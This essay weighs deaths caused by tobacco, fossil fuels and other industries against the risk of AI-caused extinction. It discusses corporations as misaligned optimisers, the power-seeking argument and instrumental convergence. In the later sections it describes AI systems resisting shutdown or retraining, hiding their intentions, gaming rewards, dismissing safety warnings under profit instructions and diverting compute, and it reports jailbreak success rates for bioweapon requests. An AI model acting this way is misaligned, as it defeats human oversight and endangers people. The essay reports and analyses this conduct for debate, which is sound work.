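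Altogether, the agency estimates that firms destroy between 4 and 9 per cent of the textiles put on the European market before anyone uses them, or 264,000 to 594,000 tonnes a year. The lower figure matches a fifth of 21 per cent. The upper one seems to come from online shopping, where customers return about 20 per cent of the clothes they buy and firms destroy between 22 and 43 per cent of those returns, or almost 9 per cent of sales at most. But only 11 per cent of textiles and clothing were sold online in 2020, so applying that rate to all textiles probably overstates the tonnage. The agency, however, suspects that the true share is higher than its estimate, because few companies report what they do with unsold goods and nobody checks the reports.

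A returned dress isn't necessarily a sign of overproduction either, because it may not have fitted. The agency also counts recycling as destruction, since a recycler has to shred the garment.

Estimates of the environmental harm are similarly imprecise. Making the fibre for the destroyed textiles released between 132,000 and 5.6 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent. The top of that range, which excludes emissions from spinning, dyeing and sewing, is slightly less than Sweden's net emissions in 2021. This waste is unusually pointless, but nobody has linked it to anything like the number of deaths that tobacco causes.

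### Planned coal, oil and gas

One can estimate the excess production of fossil fuels directly if one accepts a climate target as the measure of how much is enough. The Production Gap Report (2025) found that governments plan to produce 120 per cent more fossil fuels in 2030 than is consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and 77 per cent more than is consistent with 2°C. More than half of the planned output is therefore excess by the stricter target, and over two fifths by the looser one.

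Planned coal output is 500 per cent above the median path for limiting warming to 1.5°C, compared with 92 per cent for gas and 31 per cent for oil. Governments' plans for 2030 would also produce 35 per cent more fossil fuel than their own climate pledges imply.

However, producers may not extract all the fuel they plan to. World demand for all three fuels may peak before 2030 under existing policies, which would leave some producers without buyers for part of their planned output. They would then have idle mines and wells, much as the steelmakers have idle capacity, but less carbon dioxide would enter the atmosphere. The size of the excess also depends on the temperature limit used to measure it, and the output implied by a limit that diplomats agreed on may not be what an economist would consider best.

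### Data centres

The AI industry is also a producer, and it uses a lot of electricity. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. It put investment in data centres at half a trillion dollars in 2024. These figures cover all computing, including video streaming and office email, but AI is the main reason for the expected growth.

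In his essay *Is AI the Paperclip?*, Nicholas Carr, a writer on technology and culture, argues that the build-out of AI is itself the runaway production Bostrom imagined, with AI as the paperclip rather than the paperclip maker.

The reversal is clever, and the expected growth in electricity use gives it some support, because more than doubling in six years is very fast for heavy industry. But data centres use 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, while Bostrom's machine would use up the whole Earth. His machine also needs no customers, whereas a company that builds data centres has to stop when its customers and investors stop paying. Doctorow's account of growth stocks suggests that investors may keep paying for longer than they should, which would leave firms with more computing power than they can sell. That would be overproduction in the everyday sense, though nobody can be sure in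 advance that it will happen.

In the economists' sense, the answer depends mostly on where the electricity comes from. A data centre that runs on coal power adds smoke and carbon dioxide that its customers don't pay for, just as a steel mill does. This harm is the same whether the computers inside are designing medicines or forging voices, so it counts as ordinary industrial pollution rather than harm from AI products.

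### Counting the same death twice

Many deaths have more than one cause, so adding up the deaths attributed to each cause can count some of them twice. Suppose that smoking and air pollution each account for 30 per cent of deaths from a disease. Ending smoking would prevent 30 deaths in every 100. Clean air would then prevent 30 per cent of the remaining 70, which is 21, for a total of 51. Adding the two percentages gives 60 because the nine deaths that either change alone would have prevented are counted twice.

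The figure of 2.7 million deaths in the WHO's European Region is the sum of eight rows in a table, with no allowance for overlap between the risks, and the 31 per cent in the 2026 article is also a simple sum. The European table gives enough detail for a rough correction. If the risks work independently and affect all causes of death equally, removing all of them would prevent about 22 per cent of deaths, rather than the 24.5 per cent given by the sum. But tobacco, salt and dirty air all act largely on the heart and lungs, which increases the overlap. If the risks acted on only half of all deaths, the figure would be about 20 per cent. The published European total is therefore probably about a tenth to a fifth too high, a smaller error than the disagreement over fossil fuels.

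Adding figures from different studies can count the same deaths twice. For example, the 158,000 people killed by particles from plastics production died of air pollution, so the total for air pollution deaths already includes them.

### Excess output, or the product itself

The death counts measure the difference between the world as it is and one in which nobody smoked, drank or burned coal. Cutting output to its best level would remove only part of that damage, as in the earlier worked example.

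No one has worked out how large that part is for the four industries together, and it must vary a great deal between them. Abruptly ending fossil fuel use would eliminate the smoke but also most of the world's heating and transport, so the best output for next year is well above zero. The case that the world needs many cigarettes is much weaker.

A smoker's own death, however, is not an external cost. Smoking killed 7.69 million people in 2019, according to *Spatial, temporal, and demographic patterns in prevalence of smoking tobacco use*, a paper in *The Lancet*. Gilmore and colleagues give about 9 million for all kinds of tobacco. Secondhand smoke accounts for most of the difference, a little over a million deaths. On a strict reading of the economists' definition, only the deaths from secondhand smoke are evidence that the industry makes too much.

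The strict reading assumes that smokers know what they are buying and could stop if they wished. Chartres and colleagues cite internal documents showing that tobacco executives knew for decades that smoking caused cancer and that nicotine was addictive, and hid both facts. A person who took up smoking in 1960 because they trusted the companies' assurances was misled about what they were buying. This argument is weaker for someone who started last year in a country with warnings on every packet, but it still applies in part, because nicotine is as addictive as ever and many smokers start in their teens. It is reasonable to count a large share of smokers' deaths as harm from overproduction, as long as one states that they are included.

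### Buyers and governments

An attributable fraction doesn't show how responsibility should be divided. A death from lung cancer may need a company to make the cigarettes, a person to smoke them and a government to allow the sale, and the statistics would be the same if any one of the three were solely responsible. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the 2026 article, told The Examination that the value of counting deaths by company is that it "shifts the responsibility for chronic disease to corporations". That is a moral and political aim, and it may be a good one, but the numbers don't justify it.

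China National Tobacco Corporation, which The Examination found to be the deadliest company in the world, is state-owned. It sells at least 97 per cent of the cigarettes in China, where tobacco killed at least 59.1 million people between 1990 and 2023, including deaths from secondhand smoke. Applying that share to the death toll gives about 57 million deaths. On the study's central estimates, tobacco killed an average of 2 million people a year in China over that period, a large part of the world's total.

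China Tobacco's profits and taxes came to $226 billion in 2025, or 7.3 per cent of the central government's revenue, and the company effectively regulates itself. Its harm still counts as commercial, since Gilmore and colleagues include state-owned firms in their definition, but it can't be blamed on the pursuit of private profit, because private shareholders have little to do with it. Much the same is true of fossil fuels, where the Production Gap Report finds the excess in governments' plans.

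### Deaths late in life, and benefits left out

Chronic diseases mostly kill older people, so a death from smoking usually takes fewer years of life than a death in childhood. Health researchers account for this by counting disability-adjusted life-years, each a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Smoking caused 200 million of them in 2019, or 26 for each death. The average smoker killed by smoking loses fewer than 26 years of life, because some of those 26 are years of illness and the Global Burden of Disease study measures early death against a very long life expectancy. Even so, the loss is much larger than the last few months of people who were already dying.

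The death counts also leave out the products' benefits. Plastic tubing and syringes keep patients alive, fossil fuels run ambulances, and most people who drink enjoy it. Chartres and colleagues mention vaccines as a benefit of commerce, but research on the commercial determinants of health is mainly about harm. *Commercial determinants of health* (Sell, Nigg and colleagues, 2026), a review of German research on the subject, included only articles that took a critical view of companies or used the field's name. This is a sensible way to find out how companies cause disease, but it can't show whether people would be better off without the companies.

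Both totals also leave out some harms. Gilmore and colleagues point out that their 19 million excludes deaths from lead, prescribed opioids and toxic waste dumped in rivers. The European total excludes deaths from obesity or high blood pressure that unhealthy products cause indirectly.

### How large the harm is

A cautious count would leave out food and chemicals, where the evidence is weakest, and include 7.2 million deaths from tobacco, 1.8 million from alcohol and 1.7 million from fossil fuels. Deducting a sixth for double counting leaves about 9 million deaths a year, or roughly one death in seven. A total of about 20 million requires accepting the four dietary stand-ins for ultra-processed food and attributing most of the world's air pollution to fossil fuels. The total of 33 million requires blaming companies for nearly everything wrong with people's diets, and is too high to rely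 on.

Far fewer of these deaths come from overproduction. A cautious count, limited to people killed by secondhand smoke or fossil-fuel pollution, is about 3 million a year, and some of those people would still die if output fell to its best level. The number could be several times larger if the higher estimates for air pollution are right, or if addicted and misled smokers are included. Unsold goods add a lot of waste but very few known deaths.

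## The case for putting harm by corporations first

Tobacco and fuel smoke will kill millions of people next year whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. People who would deal with such harms before the risk of extinction from AI have five main reasons:

1. The harm is certain, and certain harm should come before harm that may never happen.
2. Governments know how to reduce it, and effort does the most good where tested remedies exist.
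3. Its victims are alive and often poor, and a society owes most to the people it is already wronging.
4. Corporations are already misaligned optimisers, and anyone who fears such things should start with the ones that exist.
5. Dangerous AI would come from companies under the same commercial pressure, so relieving that pressure would reduce both harms.

Each reason combines a factual claim with a claim about what should come first. The factual claims are mostly sound, except the one about optimisers, which needs a lot of qualification. The claims about what should come first are harder to defend.

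### Certain harm

The harm certainly exists, but its size is uncertain. Estimates of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution range from under two million a year to over ten million. The principle that certain harms should come before uncertain ones is also doubtful, because a small chance of a huge loss can matter more than a small loss that is certain. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and nobody thinks they should fix a dripping tap first.

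A more careful version of the argument is that it's easier to tell whether efforts to reduce corporate harm are working. A health ministry that raises the tobacco tax can count cigarettes sold and, years later, cases of lung cancer, and try something else if neither falls. People who work to prevent extinction can test whether an AI model behaves well, but if humanity survives, they can't tell whether their work saved it or it was never in danger. This is a good reason to distrust precise claims about how much risk their work removes, but not a reason to treat the risk as zero.

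### Tested remedies

In theory, the same remedies suit both problems. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Kee Siong Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) treat the paperclip machine as a kind of polluter. They consider a pollution tax, a fixed number of tradable permits, and a rule adapted from auction theory under which each agent pays for the loss its presence causes everyone else. Suppose a machine would gain $100 by turning a park into a paperclip factory, and the neighbours would lose $150. Under the auction rule, it would have to pay $150, so it leaves the park alone. If the neighbours would lose only $60, it pays $60 and builds.

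Ng and colleagues point out that a tax works only if some authority knows enough to set the price and can enforce payment. Governments can make an oil company pay, even if they often choose not to. They couldn't make a machine pay if it could outwit them, and after extinction nobody would be left to collect the tax. So the remedies for pollution are better tested than any remedy for a superintelligence.

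The priority also depends on what additional effort would achieve. If ministers already know that a higher tobacco tax would save lives but don't raise it because of lobbying, more research will do little, though more campaigning might do a lot. Remedies for AI risk, meanwhile, will stay untested until somebody works on them. The argument for putting corporate harm first is stronger for particular measures that are cheap, effective and politically feasible than for corporate harm in general.

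### Living victims, many of them poor

Most of the world's smokers live in low- and middle-income countries, and the people who breathe the most smoke from a coal plant rarely own shares in it. Extinction would kill these people too, so preventing it would protect poor people alive today as well as people in the distant future.

The remaining argument is about justice. The owners of the coal plant profit while its neighbours breathe the smoke, and the neighbours have a complaint against them that doesn't depend on the number of deaths. An earthquake that killed as many people would be as great a loss, but it would wrong nobody. People who give extra weight to wrongs will therefore rank corporate harm higher than they would by counting deaths alone. But the same argument counts against AI companies that knowingly risk extinction, because they wrong the billions of people they endanger, most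 of whom never agreed to the risk and won't share in the profits.

### Corporations as artificial agents

Four writers developed the comparison between corporations and AI from 2012 to 2017, and drew quite different conclusions from it.

Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, makes the most careful case in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. He starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation takes in information, makes plans and carries them out, so he counts it as an intelligent agent. He argues that a large corporation is a separate agent from the people inside it, citing Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He adds that companies that fail to protect their wealth die out, so the survivors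 behave as if they wanted to survive.

Kuipers also calls the risk of a takeover by intelligent machines "very small", but he gives no argument for this, and it doesn't follow from anything he shows about corporations. He sees a danger that corporations will subjugate people, who would live on as chickens and dairy cows do. He presents this as an avoidable dystopia. His category of corporate entities also includes governments, churches and unions, so being an artificial agent can't be what makes a tobacco company harmful.

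Tim Maly's short 2013 post on Quiet Babylon, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, responds to a story about an AI that people reward by pressing a button. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and press the button itself. Maly replies that "we already have one of those". He asserts that profit-seeking firms have added a lot of value to the world, that they cause harm in many important cases, and that they are very good at getting what they need. He raises the more dramatic idea, that profit used to match human good closely and no longer does, only in a series of questions beginning "What if". He calls the thoughts hasty and says they need about a million caveats.

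The history behind Maly's question is doubtful. *The Alignment Problem*, by the pseudonymous blogger act65, told a similar story, in which the corporation began as a tool for shared progress and later went wrong. In the discussion that followed, *My take on AI alignment, corporate misalignment and DAOs*, a commenter pointed out that the British and Dutch East India Companies came long before the railway companies in act65's account, and that investors and rulers set them up to extract wealth from colonies. The blogger accepted the correction.

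*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and covers the whole planet in strawberry fields. Chiang observes that technology companies already behave like this, growing as fast as they can and crushing their competitors. He argues that corporations, like the strawberry AI, lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether their course of action is a good idea. He grants that corporations don't operate autonomously and that the people in charge are capable of insight, but says that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

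He then says technologists are afraid because they assume that a superintelligence would be as ruthless as they are, and so have created "a devil in their own image". Chiang thinks these fears are sincere, and says only that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". That is true, but it leaves open whether the threat is real. According to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he later made the point more generally in an interview, saying that people who fear a technology are mostly afraid of what capitalism will do with it.

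In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig the same month, Charlie Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain let anyone register a company for a fee. He argues that a company's hidden goal is revenue, whatever it sells, because a company fails without it. When selling cars isn't enough, carmakers lobby for laws and roads that suit cars. He says the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses, forms a paperclip-maximising system that kills about 1.25 million people a year.

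Stross claims that the history of companies can help people predict how AI will behave, which is a reason to study both. Separately, he rejects the idea of runaway machine intelligence because it resembles Christianity, and "if it looks like a religion, it's probably a religion". That is a poor argument, since a prediction can resemble a religious one and still come true.

All four writers mean that a company's goals conflict with the public's. Lawyers who make the comparison often mean a conflict between a company's owners and its managers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's view that AI alignment is "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance", which is how to get managers to serve owners. By that standard, a tobacco company that earns as much as it can for its shareholders is well aligned. The shareholders get what they asked for,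 as the AI's makers do in Bostrom's version of the paperclip story, and other people are harmed.

### Alexander's reply to Chiang

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in 2018, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts the likeness between corporations and a superintelligent AI. People at Facebook know that offline friendships are valuable, he writes, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He adds that a superintelligence might likewise understand human values and not care about them.

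He objects to using the similarity between corporations and AI as evidence that AI is safe. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but nobody concludes from this that fusion plants are impossible. If corporations and AI both optimise ruthlessly, and corporations do harm, the natural guess is that AI could too.

Alexander also rejects measuring risk by guessing at motives. Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and some people in Hollywood have behaved terribly, but their behaviour doesn't change how carbon dioxide affects the climate. He adds that the worry about AI started with Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later.

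Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. That objection is partly fair, since Alexander's reply doesn't address Chiang's claim if it is only that capitalism is dangerous in the way billionaires think AI is. But Chiang also ranks the two dangers when he tells readers that they should worry about Google's market power and don't need to worry about its DeepMind laboratory.

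Chiang makes one argument about AI itself, which is that superintelligence is so vague an idea that it could as easily turn out to be a helpful genie or a harmless mathematician as something dangerous. One of Alexander's commenters replied that if it could take any of a billion forms, only someone lacking imagination would think most of them safe. Alexander's post shows that a person can accept everything Chiang says about corporations and still not know how large the risk from AI is. It doesn't show, or try to show, that AI is dangerous.

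### How corporations differ from AI systems

In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles notes that people draw three incompatible conclusions from comparing corporations to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about the world in general. Some conclude that corporations need much tighter control. Others conclude that AI will be fine, because corporations have made people richer with fairly minor side effects. Still others hope to learn how to control AI from the way governments control companies. Judging between these conclusions requires looking at how AGI and corporations differ.

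A company can design a better aircraft than any one engineer because it can divide up the work, but it can't easily think of a better strategy than its best strategist. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Garry Kasparov's chess win against players around the world who cooperated over the internet. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* concludes that companies are superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense.

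Miles illustrates the limit with a small simulation. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a company asks many people and keeps the best idea. With two people the best idea averages 111. With a hundred it averages 150, and with a thousand about 165, so ten times as many people add only 15 points. Asking all seven billion people would bring the average to roughly 230. Miles gives lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which fit a standard deviation nearer 10, but the returns diminish either way. Even these figures overstate how well a company would do, because they assume that managers always recognise the best idea.

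Companies are also slow. They can do an enormous amount of work, but they can't react faster than the people in them, and Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can control them. An AI system could be both productive and quick.

A corporation's human staff matter most for the risk of extinction. As Arbital remarks, even a tobacco company consists of people who might object to being turned into paperclips. Executives also have interests of their own, since one who orders a crime for the company's benefit risks prison while most of the gain goes to others. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, notes that people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human agents and shareholders.

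Employees are a much weaker safeguard against ordinary harm than against extinction. Tobacco companies' employees helped hide the dangers of smoking for decades, and most of the people who died were customers. People inside a company tend to resist a plan that would kill them and their families next month, but go along with one that will kill strangers in thirty years. This helps explain how corporations can do so much damage without coming close to causing human extinction.

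Companies also depend on the people around them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy and that about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. A firm needs customers with money and workers who can turn up. It also faces governments and rival firms whose people are just as clever as its own. Stross mentions that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20, mostly because companies take one another over. No single company comes close to the dominance of the paperclip machine.

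### What automation changes

These differences may not last. The blogger act65 argues that automation is already removing them, and gives the example of a trading program, calling it "a corporation in a box". It has no staff who might object and no customers to please, and it can destroy billions in value within minutes.

The trading program example proves less than it seems to. Such a program depends on other traders, an exchange that accepts its orders and courts that recognise its winnings, and the exchange can halt trading. It is also good at only one thing. act65 needs evidence that companies lose their internal checks when they hand general judgement to AI.

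In an experiment reported in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had eight AI models review documents for an imaginary maker of cleaning products. Each document contained an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from an employee. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the level that had to be reported to the board. In some cases, the models' instructions included a paragraph that made profitability the main objective and also warned them not to overlook serious risks.

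With that paragraph, the models recommended telling the board in 60.5 per cent of cases, compared with 74.4 per cent without it, and they dismissed the warning 6.8 percentage points more often. They almost always identified the risk but were more likely to give a financial reason for setting it aside. Telling the models to maximise growth or efficiency had a similar effect, while telling them to put safety first made almost no difference.

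The models varied widely, however. Two shifted by more than 15 points, while three, including Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed. In a small follow-up, the most susceptible model lost most of the bias when it spent longer reasoning. All the models reported unmistakable dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard, whatever their instructions. The study did not test human managers on the same task, and managers under orders to maximise profit might have done worse. The results therefore show that an AI employee can be a poor check on a company's conduct, but not that it is worse than the person it replaces. Newer models have also since overtaken all eight that were tested.

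Markets might restrain automated firms even if their staff don't. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose AI agents can divert computing power from useful work to a task of their own. The more they divert, the scarcer useful computing becomes and the more it earns, which draws the agents back to useful work. But Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, assumes that diversion also raises the risk of a disaster for everyone. This risk lowers the expected return on useful work more than it lowers the agent's reward for diverting, so market discipline weakens when the danger is greatest. With plausible numbers, the model predicts little diversion for now, but this isn't very reassuring because the numbers are estimates from AI models.

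Kulveit and colleagues take the argument furthest. They think an economy serves people tolerably well largely because it can't run without them. If AI does the work, firms no longer need employees, and people without wages have less to spend and so less influence over what firms make. A company that keeps humans in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. This can happen without anyone intending it or any machine rebelling.

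The law could adapt to firms run by AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company for them, which courts could punish by confiscating its assets or dissolving it. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that legal recognition made corporations powerful bodies that could reshape the law for their own ends, and that AI agents with legal rights might do the same.

If automation does remove the differences, that strengthens the case for worrying about AI more than the case for putting ordinary corporations first. Kuipers imagined a company "with no humans at all, workers or even shareholders!" Such a company would be an AI system with its own money. It would be frightening for the same reasons as AI, and those reasons don't apply to a clothing chain that burns its unsold coats.

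### Companies that build AI

One can argue without an analogy that dangerous AI will come from companies. The leading AI developers are mostly companies, and they compete for customers and investors. Doctorow told Salon that technology firms that have saturated their markets keep investors expecting growth by making promises that may never come true. Such pressure could lead a firm to release an AI system before it is safe.

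Some versions of the argument overstate the pressure on companies to serve shareholders. act65 says that a listed company is legally bound to maximise shareholder value. According to Kuipers, American directors may also consider employees, customers and the community, as long as they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interest. He thinks this matters because companies can then behave better without a change in the law.

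Reforming companies would also remove only part of the danger. Commercial pressure makes carelessness more likely, but a defence ministry, which has no shareholders, may still rush because it fears a rival country. And if Yudkowsky is right that designers can lose control of a machine's goal altogether, this could happen to a well-meaning charity too.

The argument also doesn't favour putting corporate harm ahead of extinction. It is a reason to act only if AI might be very dangerous, so nobody can consistently combine it with the claim that the danger is imaginary. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport avoids this difficulty by pointing to a different harm. He holds that AI companies have no idea how to build a superintelligence and that pursuing one does damage anyway. His position is consistent, but it depends on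 a confident forecast about technology, which the pace of AI progress makes hard to justify. For someone who takes extinction seriously, the same commercial pressure is a reason to regulate AI companies and has little to do with companies that sell coats or cigarettes.

### What the failure to control corporations implies

act65 calls society's failure to make corporations serve the public a "live demonstration" that people can't solve alignment problems, and therefore a reason to fear AI more. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses the same failure to cast doubt on that fear. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she replaces "AI" with "corporation" in a standard argument for existential risk. By that reasoning, corporations would end up controlling the future and ruining it, because they pursue goals that differ from humanity's and are more capable than individual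 people. Grace concludes that the original argument must be missing something, since hardly anyone believes this about corporations.

Grace is right that people who fear AI have to say how it differs from corporations. She considers three answers: corporations contain humans, they aren't clever enough, and they don't act as a unit. These answers are reasonable, and they make humanity's survival alongside corporations weak evidence about machines that lack all three limitations.

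*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, adds that companies are the wrong organisations to look at. The American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company, and governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, a much less comforting record than that of companies. Anyone who would put corporations first because they are powerful artificial agents should, on the same grounds, put governments before them.

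The history of regulation is better evidence than the analogy. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about the harms of smoking for decades, and governments were slow to respond. If AI companies lobby as effectively and governments move as slowly, companies could build a dangerous system before there are rules to prevent it. A late tobacco law can still save the next generation of smokers, but nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction. If the risk from AI is serious, the failure to control corporations therefore makes it more pressing.

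Comparing corporations to runaway AI can't show which problem should come first. If corporations resemble runaway AI, then runaway AI resembles corporations just as much, so ranking them requires a difference between them, such as how many people each might kill, how likely that is and how much anyone can do about it. Arbital says that anyone who calls corporations "the real danger", without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable, is derailing the discussion. That criticism is fair to someone who claims to have ranked the two, but too harsh on someone who only wants to criticise corporations.

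Only the claim that corporations are misaligned optimisers depends on the likeness between corporations and misaligned AI. The arguments from certain harm, tested remedies and justice are just as strong without it, as is the argument about AI companies. The claim about optimisers is still useful because it suggests that the damage comes more from what companies are rewarded for than from wicked executives. If so, replacing the executives will achieve little while the rewards stay the same.

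## The case that AI could end humanity, and how likely it is

Companies have harmed people for centuries without coming close to wiping them out, so the fear of extinction has to rest on something AI systems could do that companies can't. The argument is that people will build systems far more capable than themselves, and that some of these systems will have goals their makers did not intend. Most goals would give such a system reason to gain resources and resist correction, and people would fail to stop it.

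As of December 2026, there is strong evidence of fast progress towards such systems, and good evidence that AI systems do things their makers don't want, though mostly on a small scale. The claim that a system would kill everyone still rests on theory, and informed people's estimates of the chance range from far below 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

### The steps of the argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a well-known version of this case, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out as six claims about the years to 2070. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look good enough to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, the problem will grow until humanity has lost all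 control, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's argument ends with people losing power, not dying. Extinction needs a further reason for the system to kill people or destroy what they live on. The usual reason, as in the paperclip story, is that people are in the way or have something useful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post in which Sam Altman wrote that a machine which "doesn't care about us much either way" might wipe us out in pursuit of something else, since most goals could make use of resources that people now use.

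An AI system can acquire unintended goals in two ways. Developers may reward something other than what they want, as with the racing program that went round in circles collecting points. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Thorstad describes a program that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to seek the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

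Some things help a system achieve almost any goal. One is survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the stock example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Another is keeping the same goal, since a machine whose goal is more paperclips will probably end up with fewer if somebody changes that goal. Money, information and computing power are also useful for almost anything. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. It would explain why a system with a harmless-looking goal might resist its makers' attempts to switch it off or retrain it.

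People could stop such a system if they noticed in time, so the argument depends on the assumption that a system much cleverer than its makers would hide its intentions until it could win. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) quotes an AI researcher who told the news site Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

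People could also end humanity by misusing AI, even if the AI were perfectly obedient. Somebody would have to want mass death, get past developers' safeguards, make a working weapon and overwhelm the world's defences. The security company Gray Swan tests the safeguards by trying to trick models into helping with biological and chemical weapons. In its public record of results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an attack seeking help with biological weapons had a 6.2 per cent chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty would be about 72 per cent. An attacker who got an answer this way would still be far from having a working weapon.

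Killing everyone is also much harder than killing a great many people. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that even the worst pandemic might miss some remote islands and uncontacted Amazonian tribes. It suggests that forecasters rank AI above other causes of extinction because an AI could hunt down the survivors.

### Multiplying the steps

People estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), gave a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they did, they would lose control of their future. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which people survive but never regain control.

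The method shows where two people disagree. Someone who thinks such machines are now 90 per cent likely, and accepts Ord's 20 per cent chance of losing control of them, gets an overall risk of 18 per cent. Someone who agrees about the machines but puts the chance of losing control at 2 per cent gets 1.8 per cent. Recent progress mostly affects the chance that people will build the machines, while much of the disagreement is about what would happen next.

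Using more steps doesn't necessarily make the estimate better. Six steps that are each 80 per cent likely, given the earlier ones, have a combined probability of 26 per cent, but at 60 per cent each the result is 5 per cent. It's hard to say whether "the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control" is 60 or 80 per cent likely, and the same choice made at all six steps changes the answer about fivefold. The product also covers only one route to disaster. A 5 per cent risk of extinction by takeover and an independent 2 per cent risk through misuse would make 6.9 per cent altogether.

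### Who gives which odds

The published estimates differ partly because researchers asked different people about different events.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 29 AI experts in a tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | To 2100 | Median 3% |
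| 88 superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | To 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts on a forecasting panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | To 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | To 2100 | Median 25% |

The survey of AI researchers is the most widely quoted. AI Impacts, the group where Katja Grace works, reached about 18,500 people in October 2023, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes the question behind the 5 per cent figure, which was about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that the headlines were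 about AI wiping out humanity, which is only one of the two outcomes in the question.

The researchers' mean is three times their median because some gave very high estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of those surveyed gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The mean changed little with a time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it at 14.4 per cent for the next 100 years.

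The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about extinction alone. Its often-quoted result of about 3 per cent this century was the median among AI experts only. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave about an eighth of that. Excluding a few answers of zero, the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37 per cent. The tournament's reading material may have influenced the answers, because it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 per cent.

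The newest forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI remains a capable assistant, and 10 per cent if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12 per cent for a disaster of this size. The newer estimates are no higher despite four years of fast progress, but the two groups of experts were not the same.

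The panel gave no figure for extinction, but the tournament's results suggest a rough one. The tournament's experts put extinction at 3 per cent, a quarter of the 12 per cent they gave for the smaller disaster. If the same ratio holds for the panel, its answers imply an extinction risk of between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent by 2100.

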